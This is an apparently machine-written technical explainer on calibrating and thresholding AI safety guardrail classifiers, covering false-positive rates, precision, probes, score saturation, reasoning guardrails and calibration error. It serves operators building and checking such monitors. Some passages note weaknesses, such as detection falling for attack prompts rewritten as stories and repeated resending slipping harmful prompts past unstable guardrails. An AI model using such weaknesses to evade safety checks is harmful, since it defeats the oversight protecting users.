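# Calibrating guardrail scores and adjusting how strictly they are enforced

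## What a guardrail score and a threshold do

A safety guardrail is a classifier that screens an AI system's prompts and answers for harmful content. It gives each one a score, with higher scores indicating greater risk, and flags those that reach a chosen threshold. When something is flagged, the operator can have the system refuse to answer or send the exchange to a slower and better check. The threshold determines how many harmless requests the service turns away and how many harmful ones it lets through. A guardrail with excellent test results can do badly on both counts if its threshold is set using the wrong data.

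### Where a guardrail sits

Most guardrails are language models that their developers have fine-tuned to judge text. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI agents, lists Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard among those that classify prompts, answers or the two together. Reading the prompt and answer together helps because an answer can look harmless on its own. For that reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's guardrails, replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the answer alongside its prompt while the model is still writing.

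Other guardrails use a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt, and engineers can train a small classifier on them, called a probe. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing extra to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini. They put the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a second language model for the same job.

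Whatever the guardrail reads, the decision rule is the same. With *s*(*x*) for the score of input *x* and *t* for the threshold:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge t$$

A system can apply several thresholds to the same score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a security team that sets three thresholds by the share of benign inputs that reach them: 0.1% for blocking, 1% for raising an alert, and 10% for escalating. Anthropic's system works in two stages. In a trial on live traffic, a probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two scores combined led to a flag on 0.05% of queries. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm there uses some computation but isn't noticed by users.

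### Reading the counts

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At some threshold its guardrail flags 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 0.1%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the flagged share of the benign column, 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or true-positive rate, is the flagged share of the harmful column, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The FPR and detection rate together make up the operating point. Precision comes from the top row and is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 900 of 10,890, or about 8%.

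If a guardrail receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and it catches 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, it produces about eleven false flags for every correct one. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, and the detection rate falls to 70%. The guardrail now flags 700 harmful requests and 999 benign ones, so its precision rises to about 41%. Each day there are 8,991 fewer false flags, but 200 more harmful requests get through, and these figures alone don't determine whether that is a good trade.

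With π for prevalence, *D* for detection rate and *F* for FPR, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

At a prevalence of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the FPR must fall to about 0.09% before half of the flags are correct. Reading a low FPR as a sign that most flags are correct is the base-rate fallacy. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that deviate from their instructions, calculates a precision of about 60% for its best detector, which has a detection rate of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6% on a test set where 8.1% of cases are bad. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same detection rate and FPR would give a precision of under 2%.

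Published rates are often flag rates, which count both correct and false flags. In the table, the flag rate is 1.09%, slightly above the FPR. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. On a million requests, that would be 3,800 extra refusals, compared with 500 at the newer system's rate of 0.05%. Precision can't be calculated from either figure, because neither comes with a count of how many refusals were correct.

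Nearly every guardrail paper reports two summary measures, and both need careful interpretation. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate at one threshold. It is 0.15 at the threshold used in the table and 0.52 at the higher threshold. Because F1 includes precision, it changes with prevalence. On a benchmark where half of the inputs are harmful, F1 is 0.94 at the first threshold and 0.82 at the higher one. F1 therefore favours the lower threshold on the benchmark and the higher one on the traffic, even though the guardrail and its error rates are the same in both. Choosing a threshold by its F1 on a balanced test set in effect tunes it for traffic in which half of the inputs are harmful.

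AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The day's traffic contains 999 million such pairs, and AUROC is the share of them that the guardrail puts in the right order. It can't be calculated from the counts in the table, which are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.89 to 0.999. Nor does AUROC determine the counts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that if an update to the underlying model raises every score by the same amount, the order of the pairs and the AUROC don't change, but benign prompts that were just below the threshold now cross it. AUROC also averages over the full range of false-positive rates, most of which no operator would accept. Arp, Quiring and colleagues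 (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, plot one set of artificial scores, with one positive case for every hundred negative, in two ways. The receiver operating characteristic curve looks excellent, but the plot of precision against recall shows that the detector is too imprecise for many security uses.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers by choosing thresholds at which the system refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. This is threshold calibration, which means picking *t* so that a stated share of benign traffic scores at or above it (or a share of all traffic, which is nearly the same when harm is rare). Other papers use "calibration" for a property of the score itself, called probability calibration here. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González,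 Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines a classifier as well calibrated on a sample if exactly 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are positive, and likewise for every other score.

A guardrail can have a calibrated threshold without calibrated probabilities, or the reverse. If a guardrail ignores its input and draws a score uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.99 gives an FPR and a detection rate of 1% in the long run. The threshold is perfectly calibrated for a 1% FPR, but the scores are worthless as probabilities. If a guardrail instead gives every request a score of 0.001, and 0.1% of requests are harmful, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold gives an FPR of 1% because every threshold flags either all requests or none.

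Working guardrails show the same split in milder form. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models and found Qwen3Guard among the strongest at telling harmful from harmless text, but its confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was also wrong at a stated confidence above 90% substantially more often than LLaDA-Guard.

Berlin deliberately separates the two properties. His method rescales scores so that 0.1% of benign inputs always score 0.5 or higher. He notes that the same rescaling would also work on a detector that caught almost nothing at that threshold.

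A change in prevalence also affects the two properties differently. It doesn't change an FPR, which depends only on benign scores, but it can make a calibrated probability wrong. González and colleagues observe that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples whose prevalence differs. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on a benchmark where half of the inputs are harmful, so the odds of harm are 4 to 1. In traffic with one harmful request per 999 benign ones, and nothing else changed, the odds at the same score are 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, found this problem in practice. The detector's probabilities were close to right over all benchmarks pooled but well off within the typical single benchmark, where the share of positive cases differed, although it still ranked cases well there.

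### Stricter threshold, stricter rule

A platform that asks for stricter moderation may want the guardrail to catch more of the agreed harms, even if it also raises more false flags. Lowering the threshold does this by moving the guardrail to another operating point, without changing the correct label of any input.

Or the platform may want to forbid milder things. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions that X allows consensual adult content if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities want posts fit for a general audience. The same picture can be acceptable on X and a violation in one of those communities, so the correct label itself changes. Strictness in the proper sense is this second thing, the mildest harm that should be flagged in a given deployment.

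Ding and colleagues built a test set, FlexBench, around the distinction. Annotators sorted its inputs into five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict rule counts only the benign tier as safe, the moderate rule also counts the low tier as safe, and the loose rule counts only the high and extreme tiers as unsafe. Half of the inputs are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers, so 2,000 prompts would include 1,000 benign ones and about 250 from each other tier. A guardrail that flags exactly the 1,000 prompts above the benign tier makes no mistakes under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, the same flags on the same prompts include 500 errors, which gives the guardrail an FPR of 33% and a precision of 50%.

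A higher threshold fixes this only if extreme harm scores higher than mild harm. Many scores measure the guardrail's confidence that an input breaks some rule, so a petty insult and a bomb recipe can score equally high. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2% from the strict rule to the loose one, even though Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each. This result supports training scores on severity instead.

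### When the traffic changes

An operator sets a threshold using one set of data and applies it to another. The two sets can differ in four ways, and each difference affects a different number.

| What changes | What it disturbs directly | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | FPR | Detection rate |
| Harmful traffic | Detection rate | FPR |
| Prevalence | Precision | FPR and detection rate |
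| Definition of harm | All of them, prevalence included | Nothing |

Precision also changes whenever the FPR or detection rate changes, and the FPR depends on the mix of benign traffic. At one fixed threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. If benign traffic went from all coding prompts to one-tenth security questions, the FPR would rise from 0.7% to 1.3% without any change in the probe. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that thresholds set on curated prompts often produce more false positives than allowed on real users' prompts.

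The same probe detected 91.4% of short attack prompts written plainly, but only 57.5% once another model had rewritten such requests as stories. An operator who watches only the FPR would miss such a drop when harmful traffic changes.

A change in prevalence is called prior probability shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class look the same as before. If a wave of misuse raised the prevalence in the table from 0.1% to 1%, precision at the same threshold would rise from 8% to 48%, and reviewers would think the guardrail had improved much even though it had not changed.

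Changing the definition of harm is an example of what González and colleagues call concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Some old labels become wrong, so an operator cannot measure the new error rates on the old calibration data until someone relabels it.

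## Obtaining a score that can be thresholded

A threshold requires a numeric score, but many guardrails output a text label. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator who wants a different operating point must first obtain the score underlying that label. There are four common sources for such a score.

| Source of the score | Access needed | Cost per input | Values it can take |
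|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the "unsafe" token | Logits or token probabilities | One run of the guardrail | Nearly continuous |
| Number the model writes | Text output | One run and a few extra tokens | Often about ten in practice |
| Average of *n* sampled verdicts | Text output | *n* runs | At most *n* + 1 |
| Probe on activations | The model's internals, and labelled examples for training | Almost nothing beyond the model's own run | Nearly continuous |

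### The probability of the verdict

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a logit, an unbounded number, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, scored inputs with nine guard models by keeping the logits of the two verdict tokens and ignoring the rest:

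$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". Then *e*^2.0 is 7.39, *e*^0.5 is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, here 1.5, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score. An operator who receives probabilities instead of logits can divide the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the two probabilities. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.736 and "safe" 0.164, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.736 / 0.900, which is also 0.82.

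Deriving a score from the logits requires no extra model run, since the guardrail computes them anyway, but the provider has to release them. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of adapting a guardrail to a local language context, uses the probability of the first output token to derive its score because the guard model doesn't provide one.

### Written numbers and repeated verdicts

If a provider returns only text, the operator can ask the model to write a score, say from 0 to 100, but models use few of the values on such a scale. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model's ratings of its own answers took 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, and ratings from a language model acting as judge took 13. Almost all the ratings from each source fell on a single value. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*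 (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used seven values when it stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, and that most of its ratings were 8 or 9.

Neither test was about harm, but the limitation applies to any score. Inputs with the same value fall on the same side of every threshold, so a score with *V* distinct values gives at most *V* useful operating points. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) stresses that this holds no matter how well the score ranks inputs. Developers can train a guardrail to grade risk more finely. For example, Ding and colleagues trained one that gives scores from 0 to 100.

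An operator with access to token probabilities can also get a finer score by averaging the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model rates risk from 1 to 9. For one input, it gives "7" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.3 and "6" 0.1. For another, it gives "7" 0.6, "6" 0.3 and "8" 0.1. The most likely number is "7" both times, but the weighted averages are 7.2 and 6.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this method on language models that judged pairs of answers. The average beat the most likely number in 92 of 120 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the most likely numbers tied on 35% of pairs in one benchmark, and the average was 69% accurate on those pairs, where chance is 50%. Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 still left 24% of pairs tied.

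Averaging repeated verdicts requires only the guardrail's text output, but each repetition adds compute. The operator runs the guardrail *n* times with random sampling and uses the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. Ten runs give eleven possible scores. If all ten verdicts are "unsafe" for 2% of benign inputs, even the highest threshold that still flags anything has an FPR of 2%.

Repeated runs help only on inputs where the guardrail's verdict changes between runs, and some guardrails' verdicts rarely change. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampled a guard model for text and images that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Two independent runs disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs. At that rate, five runs would all agree on about 94 or 95% of text inputs, giving those inputs a score of exactly 0 or 1. Each run took about 10 seconds on a single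 graphics processor.

### Probes

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and usually converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a(x) + b)}}$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the vector of activations, *w* the vector of weights and *b* the constant. The sum can take almost any value, so ties are rare. A probe can score the text at every token, so one odd token with a very high score could cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average their probe's scores over consecutive tokens.

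Scores that take little compute to produce can still be accurate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes performed about as well as mid-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, using roughly a millionth of the compute. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes beat larger external models at recognising harmful requests, but the comparison favours the probes because the external models had no fine-tuning on similar data and little prompt optimisation. Probe performance also depends on the benchmark. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for small probes that read Llama-3.1-8B.

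Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which in practice only the model's developer or a user of an open-weight model has. The probe's threshold is also specific to one version of that model, as Shire and Kim's work on model updates shows.

### Saturation

A nearly continuous score can still be useless near the threshold. Suppose an operator scores 10,000 benign prompts, and the guardrail gives 9,600 of them 0.00, spreads 90 evenly between the extremes and gives 310 of them 1.00. A threshold of 0.50 has an FPR of about 3.6%, and raising it to 1.00 lowers the FPR only to 3.1%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so the operator can't get an FPR of 1%.

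This crowding at the ends of the scale is called saturation. If the 310 scores differ slightly, say between 0.9990 and 0.9999, some threshold gives an FPR of 1%, but changing that threshold in the fourth decimal place moves the FPR by whole percentage points.

Rounding can cause part of the problem. Logit differences of 8 and 12 give scores of 0.99966 and 0.999994, which both round to 1.00. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in running language models, every difference above about 6.2 gives a score of exactly 1. Setting the threshold on the logit difference itself avoids this, because the difference keeps increasing after the score has rounded to 1. Operators should store logits, since nobody can recover the order of two scores that were both logged as 1.

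Rescaling a score doesn't help if it ranks inputs in the wrong order. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the score ranks inputs, so any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged. If benign prompts have logit differences of 12 and harmful ones have 8, any threshold low enough to flag the harmful prompts also flags the benign ones.

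Guardrail scores can saturate even without lengthy reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one set of prompts with 90% to 100% confidence. Written-out reasoning seems to make saturation considerably worse.

### What reasoning does to the score

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers that reason before they answer with the same classifiers answering immediately. It tests them on safety detection, which means deciding whether a prompt or response is unsafe, and on hallucination detection, which means deciding whether a response goes beyond a document or contradicts it.

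The safety tests used nine sets of examples from eight public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails, HarmBench and XSTest. The hallucination tests used six datasets from HaluBench. The team prompted five ordinary language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) with instructions alone. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for safety detection on the training data of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guardrail, and tested two existing fine-tuned models, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, on hallucinations.

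To get a score, they supplied the start of the model's answer, up to the verdict, and read the logits of the two possible verdict tokens. When reasoning was on, they let the model finish it first.

The starkest safety result comes from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with reasoning switched on. At the default threshold of 0.5, it detected 76.9% of unsafe examples with an FPR of 15.3%. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until the FPR was at most 1%, detection fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the same fine-tuned model without reasoning. These figures are averages over the nine test sets, weighted by size.

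| FPR held to | Detection rate with reasoning | Detection rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

At an FPR of 1%, a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would catch 138 of them with reasoning and 400 without it. But accuracy at the default threshold was 3.6 percentage points higher with reasoning, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept it on. The average also includes some benchmarks on which detection with reasoning fell to zero at an FPR of 1%. At the default threshold, it had been 89.0% on HarmBench and 97.4% on XSTest.

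Reasoning lowered average detection at a 1% FPR for all nine models in the safety tests. The drop was about 2 points for Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning and for Qwen2.5-14B, but roughly 24 points for QwQ-32B and K2-Think. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on reasoning data cut its detection with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8% and raised its detection without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%. Most of the drop in this model, the most quoted case, therefore appeared only after fine-tuning.

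### Why confident mistakes cost so much

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to the model becoming more confident as it reasons. They interrupted the reasoning after every token and asked for a verdict. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "unsafe" went from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false positives, the probability rose steadily as the model reasoned.

That average is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes only benign examples that the model finally flagged. Their scores all had to end above 0.5, so the selection explains some of the climb. The histograms of scores are more convincing. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts came with lower confidence.

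Reasoning can remove many false positives and still leave recall low at a strict false positive rate (FPR). On the safety tests, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples at the default threshold without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453. An FPR of 1%, however, requires a threshold above nearly all benign scores. If the remaining false positives score 0.99, that threshold will also be above the scores of most harmful examples, so the guardrail will miss them.

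Reasoning can improve hallucination detection at a low FPR. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning had an FPR of only 2.4% at the default threshold. Because it made so few confident mistakes, tightening the FPR to 1% reduced detection only slightly. At that level, it detected 70.6% of hallucinations, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. Over all six datasets, however, reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's detection at 1% FPR from 51.8% to 39.2%.

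### Stated confidence and the remedies tested

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its verdict, and compared that number with the token probability from the same prompt. At an FPR of 1%, average detection on the safety sets was as follows.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

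Reasoning improved detection with stated confidence and worsened it with token probability, but token probability still performed better in both columns. Without reasoning, stated confidence detected nothing on five of the nine sets. The two scores ranked examples similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failures to stated confidence taking only a few values, which leaves no room to fine-tune a threshold.

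One of the two remedies they tried was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain, ranging from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's detection on ToxicChat at a 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Answering without reasoning still worked better overall.

The other remedy was to average the scores with and without reasoning. This raised QwQ-32B's detection on CovidQA to 79.2%, above either score alone. The gain is less clear in safety detection, where the average for the five ordinary language models came within about 3 points of the score without reasoning, sometimes above and sometimes below. Averaging still requires generating the full chain of reasoning, so the case for using it in a safety guardrail depends on its accuracy at looser thresholds.

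### Later results on reasoning guardrails

Two papers by Na from mid-2026 found the same weakness in other guardrails. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, at an FPR of 1%, a small classifier that gives only a label detected 44.8% of harmful inputs, while a reasoning guardrail detected 10.1%. The two have different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In a controlled experiment, Na trained one Llama model with and without reasoning and found almost identical F1 (81.35 and 81.42), but F1 does not measure performance at a strict FPR. In the paper on guardrails for images and text, 99.8% of the reasoning guardrail's scores were at 0 or 1.

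Na explains the polarised scores differently from Chegini and colleagues. Na read a guardrail's internal state early, midway and late in its reasoning and found that its confidence in harm barely changed, at about 0.67 both early and late. On this view, the guardrail settles its verdict before it writes any reasons. That fits badly with a model that reversed 705 of its 1,095 wrong flags after reasoning. Na also notes that verdicts stay stable when the reasoning is resampled, but this compares one chain of reasoning with another and can't show what the guardrail would have answered without any. The cause remains unresolved, though polarised scores have now been found in several guardrails.

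Work outside safety suggests that the effect is general. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate single answers on one benchmark, the standard deviation of its probabilities over the possible ratings was 0.039 of the scale with reasoning and 0.103 without. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested whether agreement among repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones. For a 32-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC of agreement was 0.830 with reasoning and 0.893 without. Agreement worked better without reasoning on only three of the five individual datasets, so the evidence is modest, but it does not support the idea that averaging several reasoned verdicts would repair the score.

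### Checks before use

An operator can find most of these problems in an afternoon with a few thousand benign inputs, starting by counting the distinct scores. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* rounds scores to four decimals before counting, because nobody would plausibly set a threshold more finely and floating-point noise would otherwise inflate the count. The count should cover the range where the threshold will be set, since a score can take thousands of values below 0.1 and only one above 0.99.

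The upper tail of the benign scores shows which false-positive rates (FPRs) are achievable. With 10,000 benign inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold will fall near the hundredth-highest score. The operator should list the top few hundred scores and calculate the FPR at each distinct value. If the FPR jumps from 0.2% to 3.1% between adjacent values, no threshold will give 1%. A histogram of logit differences is more useful than one of probabilities, which may put the whole tail in a single bar.

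Finally, the operator should score the same inputs twice and compare the decisions at the chosen threshold. Comparing only the FPRs can hide changes, because two runs can each flag 100 of 10,000 benign prompts and have only 60 of them in common. Na's disagreement rate was 2.5% on text and 7.8% on images, but both figures combine harmful and benign inputs, so the operator should count disagreements on benign inputs separately. Unstable scores also make it easier to get a harmful prompt through by resending it. If a guardrail flags a certain harmful prompt in 90% of independent runs, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

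## Checking whether a score can be read as a probability

A stable score with many distinct values is enough to set a threshold, but some uses require a score that can be read as a probability. An operator who weighs the damage from a false flag against the damage from a miss, or averages the scores of two guardrails, is treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of harm. Labelled data can show whether that is justified.

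### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It compares how confident a guardrail is in its verdicts with how often they are right. For an "unsafe" verdict the confidence is the score, and for a "safe" verdict it is one minus the score, so a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence that the input is safe. The tester sorts *N* labelled inputs into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the inputs:

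$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 inputs in three bins.

| Confidence | Inputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.024 |

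The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.049 or 4.9%. Its value depends on how the scores are binned. The guardrail is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the middle one, so merging these two bins makes their errors partly cancel and lowers the ECE to 2.9%, even though no score has changed.

Easy cases can make the ECE misleadingly low. If the tester adds 9,000 plainly harmless inputs and the guardrail passes them all with full confidence, the ECE falls to 0.49%, although the guardrail is no better on the original 1,000.

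ECE is also a poor guide to the scores near a strict threshold. The top bin contains 40 confident mistakes, and the ECE is the same whether they are misses or false flags. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 inputs are benign, and ten of those mistakes are benign inputs that score above every harmful one. Any threshold low enough to flag a harmful input also flags those ten, so the FPR is at least 1.1% and a 1% target can't be met. Yet those ten inputs add at most one percentage point to the ECE.

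### What testers have measured

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, testing nine guard models on 12 benchmarks with 15 bins. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging answers (MD-Judge). Results varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the answers. Llama Guard's was 10.5% on answers written by Llama 2 and 49.4% on those written by Solar, though each of these subsets had fewer than 70 answers.

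Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get around a model's safety training. On one set of them, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most about 13% when F1 is 92.8%. Most of the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts in which WildGuard had too little confidence.

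Newer guardrails are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* gives average ECEs for 13 guard models on seven benchmarks, including these:

| Guard model | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (the paper's own) | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor, and its results show how much ECE can miss. Its ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its negative log-likelihood is 1.69, compared with 0.50 for NemoGuard. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln of the probability that the guardrail gave to the correct label. The value for a wrong verdict is 0.92 at 60% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, so the difference suggests that Llama Guard 4 is far more confident when it is wrong.

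*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared dedicated guardrails with general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Excluding benchmarks that overlapped with a guardrail's training data, the average ECE was 13% for the guardrails and 20.5% for the general models. A low ECE didn't guarantee good moderation. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. In all six general models tested, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability, but token probability was better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

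### Four ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling divides the guardrail's logits by one positive number, *T*, before converting them to a score. If *z* is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, the corrected score is

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x)/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. With *z* = 3, the score is 0.95 before correction and 0.82 at *T* = 2. The operator chooses the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a labelled calibration set. A small set can be enough because *T* is the only number to fit.

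Isotonic regression also needs labelled inputs, but it can learn any curve that never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the calibration inputs from lowest to highest score and marks each as 1 if harmful and 0 if benign. Wherever a harmful input comes just before a benign one, the procedure replaces both marks with their average. It keeps merging neighbouring groups in this way until the values never fall. Five inputs marked 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. New inputs receive the value fitted at their score. Because it can fit so many shapes, the method needs more data than temperature scaling, and its highest values can be badly wrong when there are few calibration inputs near the top of the scale.

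Contextual calibration needs no data. The operator runs the guardrail on an input without content, such as a single space, to measure its default bias towards one verdict. For each real prompt, the operator then divides the probability of each verdict by that verdict's probability on the input without content, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe and a 9.5% probability of being unsafe. If it gives a real prompt 30% for "unsafe" and 70% for "safe", the divisions are 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 and 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77, and the corrected probability of "unsafe" is 3.16 / 3.93, or 0.80.

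Batch calibration does the same division, but uses the guardrail's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of its probabilities for an empty input. This works badly if the batch is mostly one class. For example, if the average score in mostly benign traffic is 0.02, an input that scores 0.02 gets a corrected score of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested three of the four methods, leaving out isotonic regression. They fitted each guardrail's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature on every other benchmark. The following are their results averaged over the six guardrails that judge prompts and the nine that judge answers.

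| Correction | Data it needs | ECE on prompts | ECE on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled inputs | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | None | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled inputs from the traffic | 25.7% | 21.4% |

These are small gains. Contextual calibration looks better when each guardrail is considered separately, since it lowered the ECE on prompts for five of the six, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labelled data is available. WildGuard's ECE rose instead, from 14.4% to 24.1%. When the input is only a space, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and any prompt that scored above 0.5% ends up above 50%. That reduced the ECE almost to zero on two benchmarks where every prompt is harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7%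 on the OpenAI Moderation set, which is mostly benign. On answers, contextual calibration made the calibration of seven of the nine guardrails worse.

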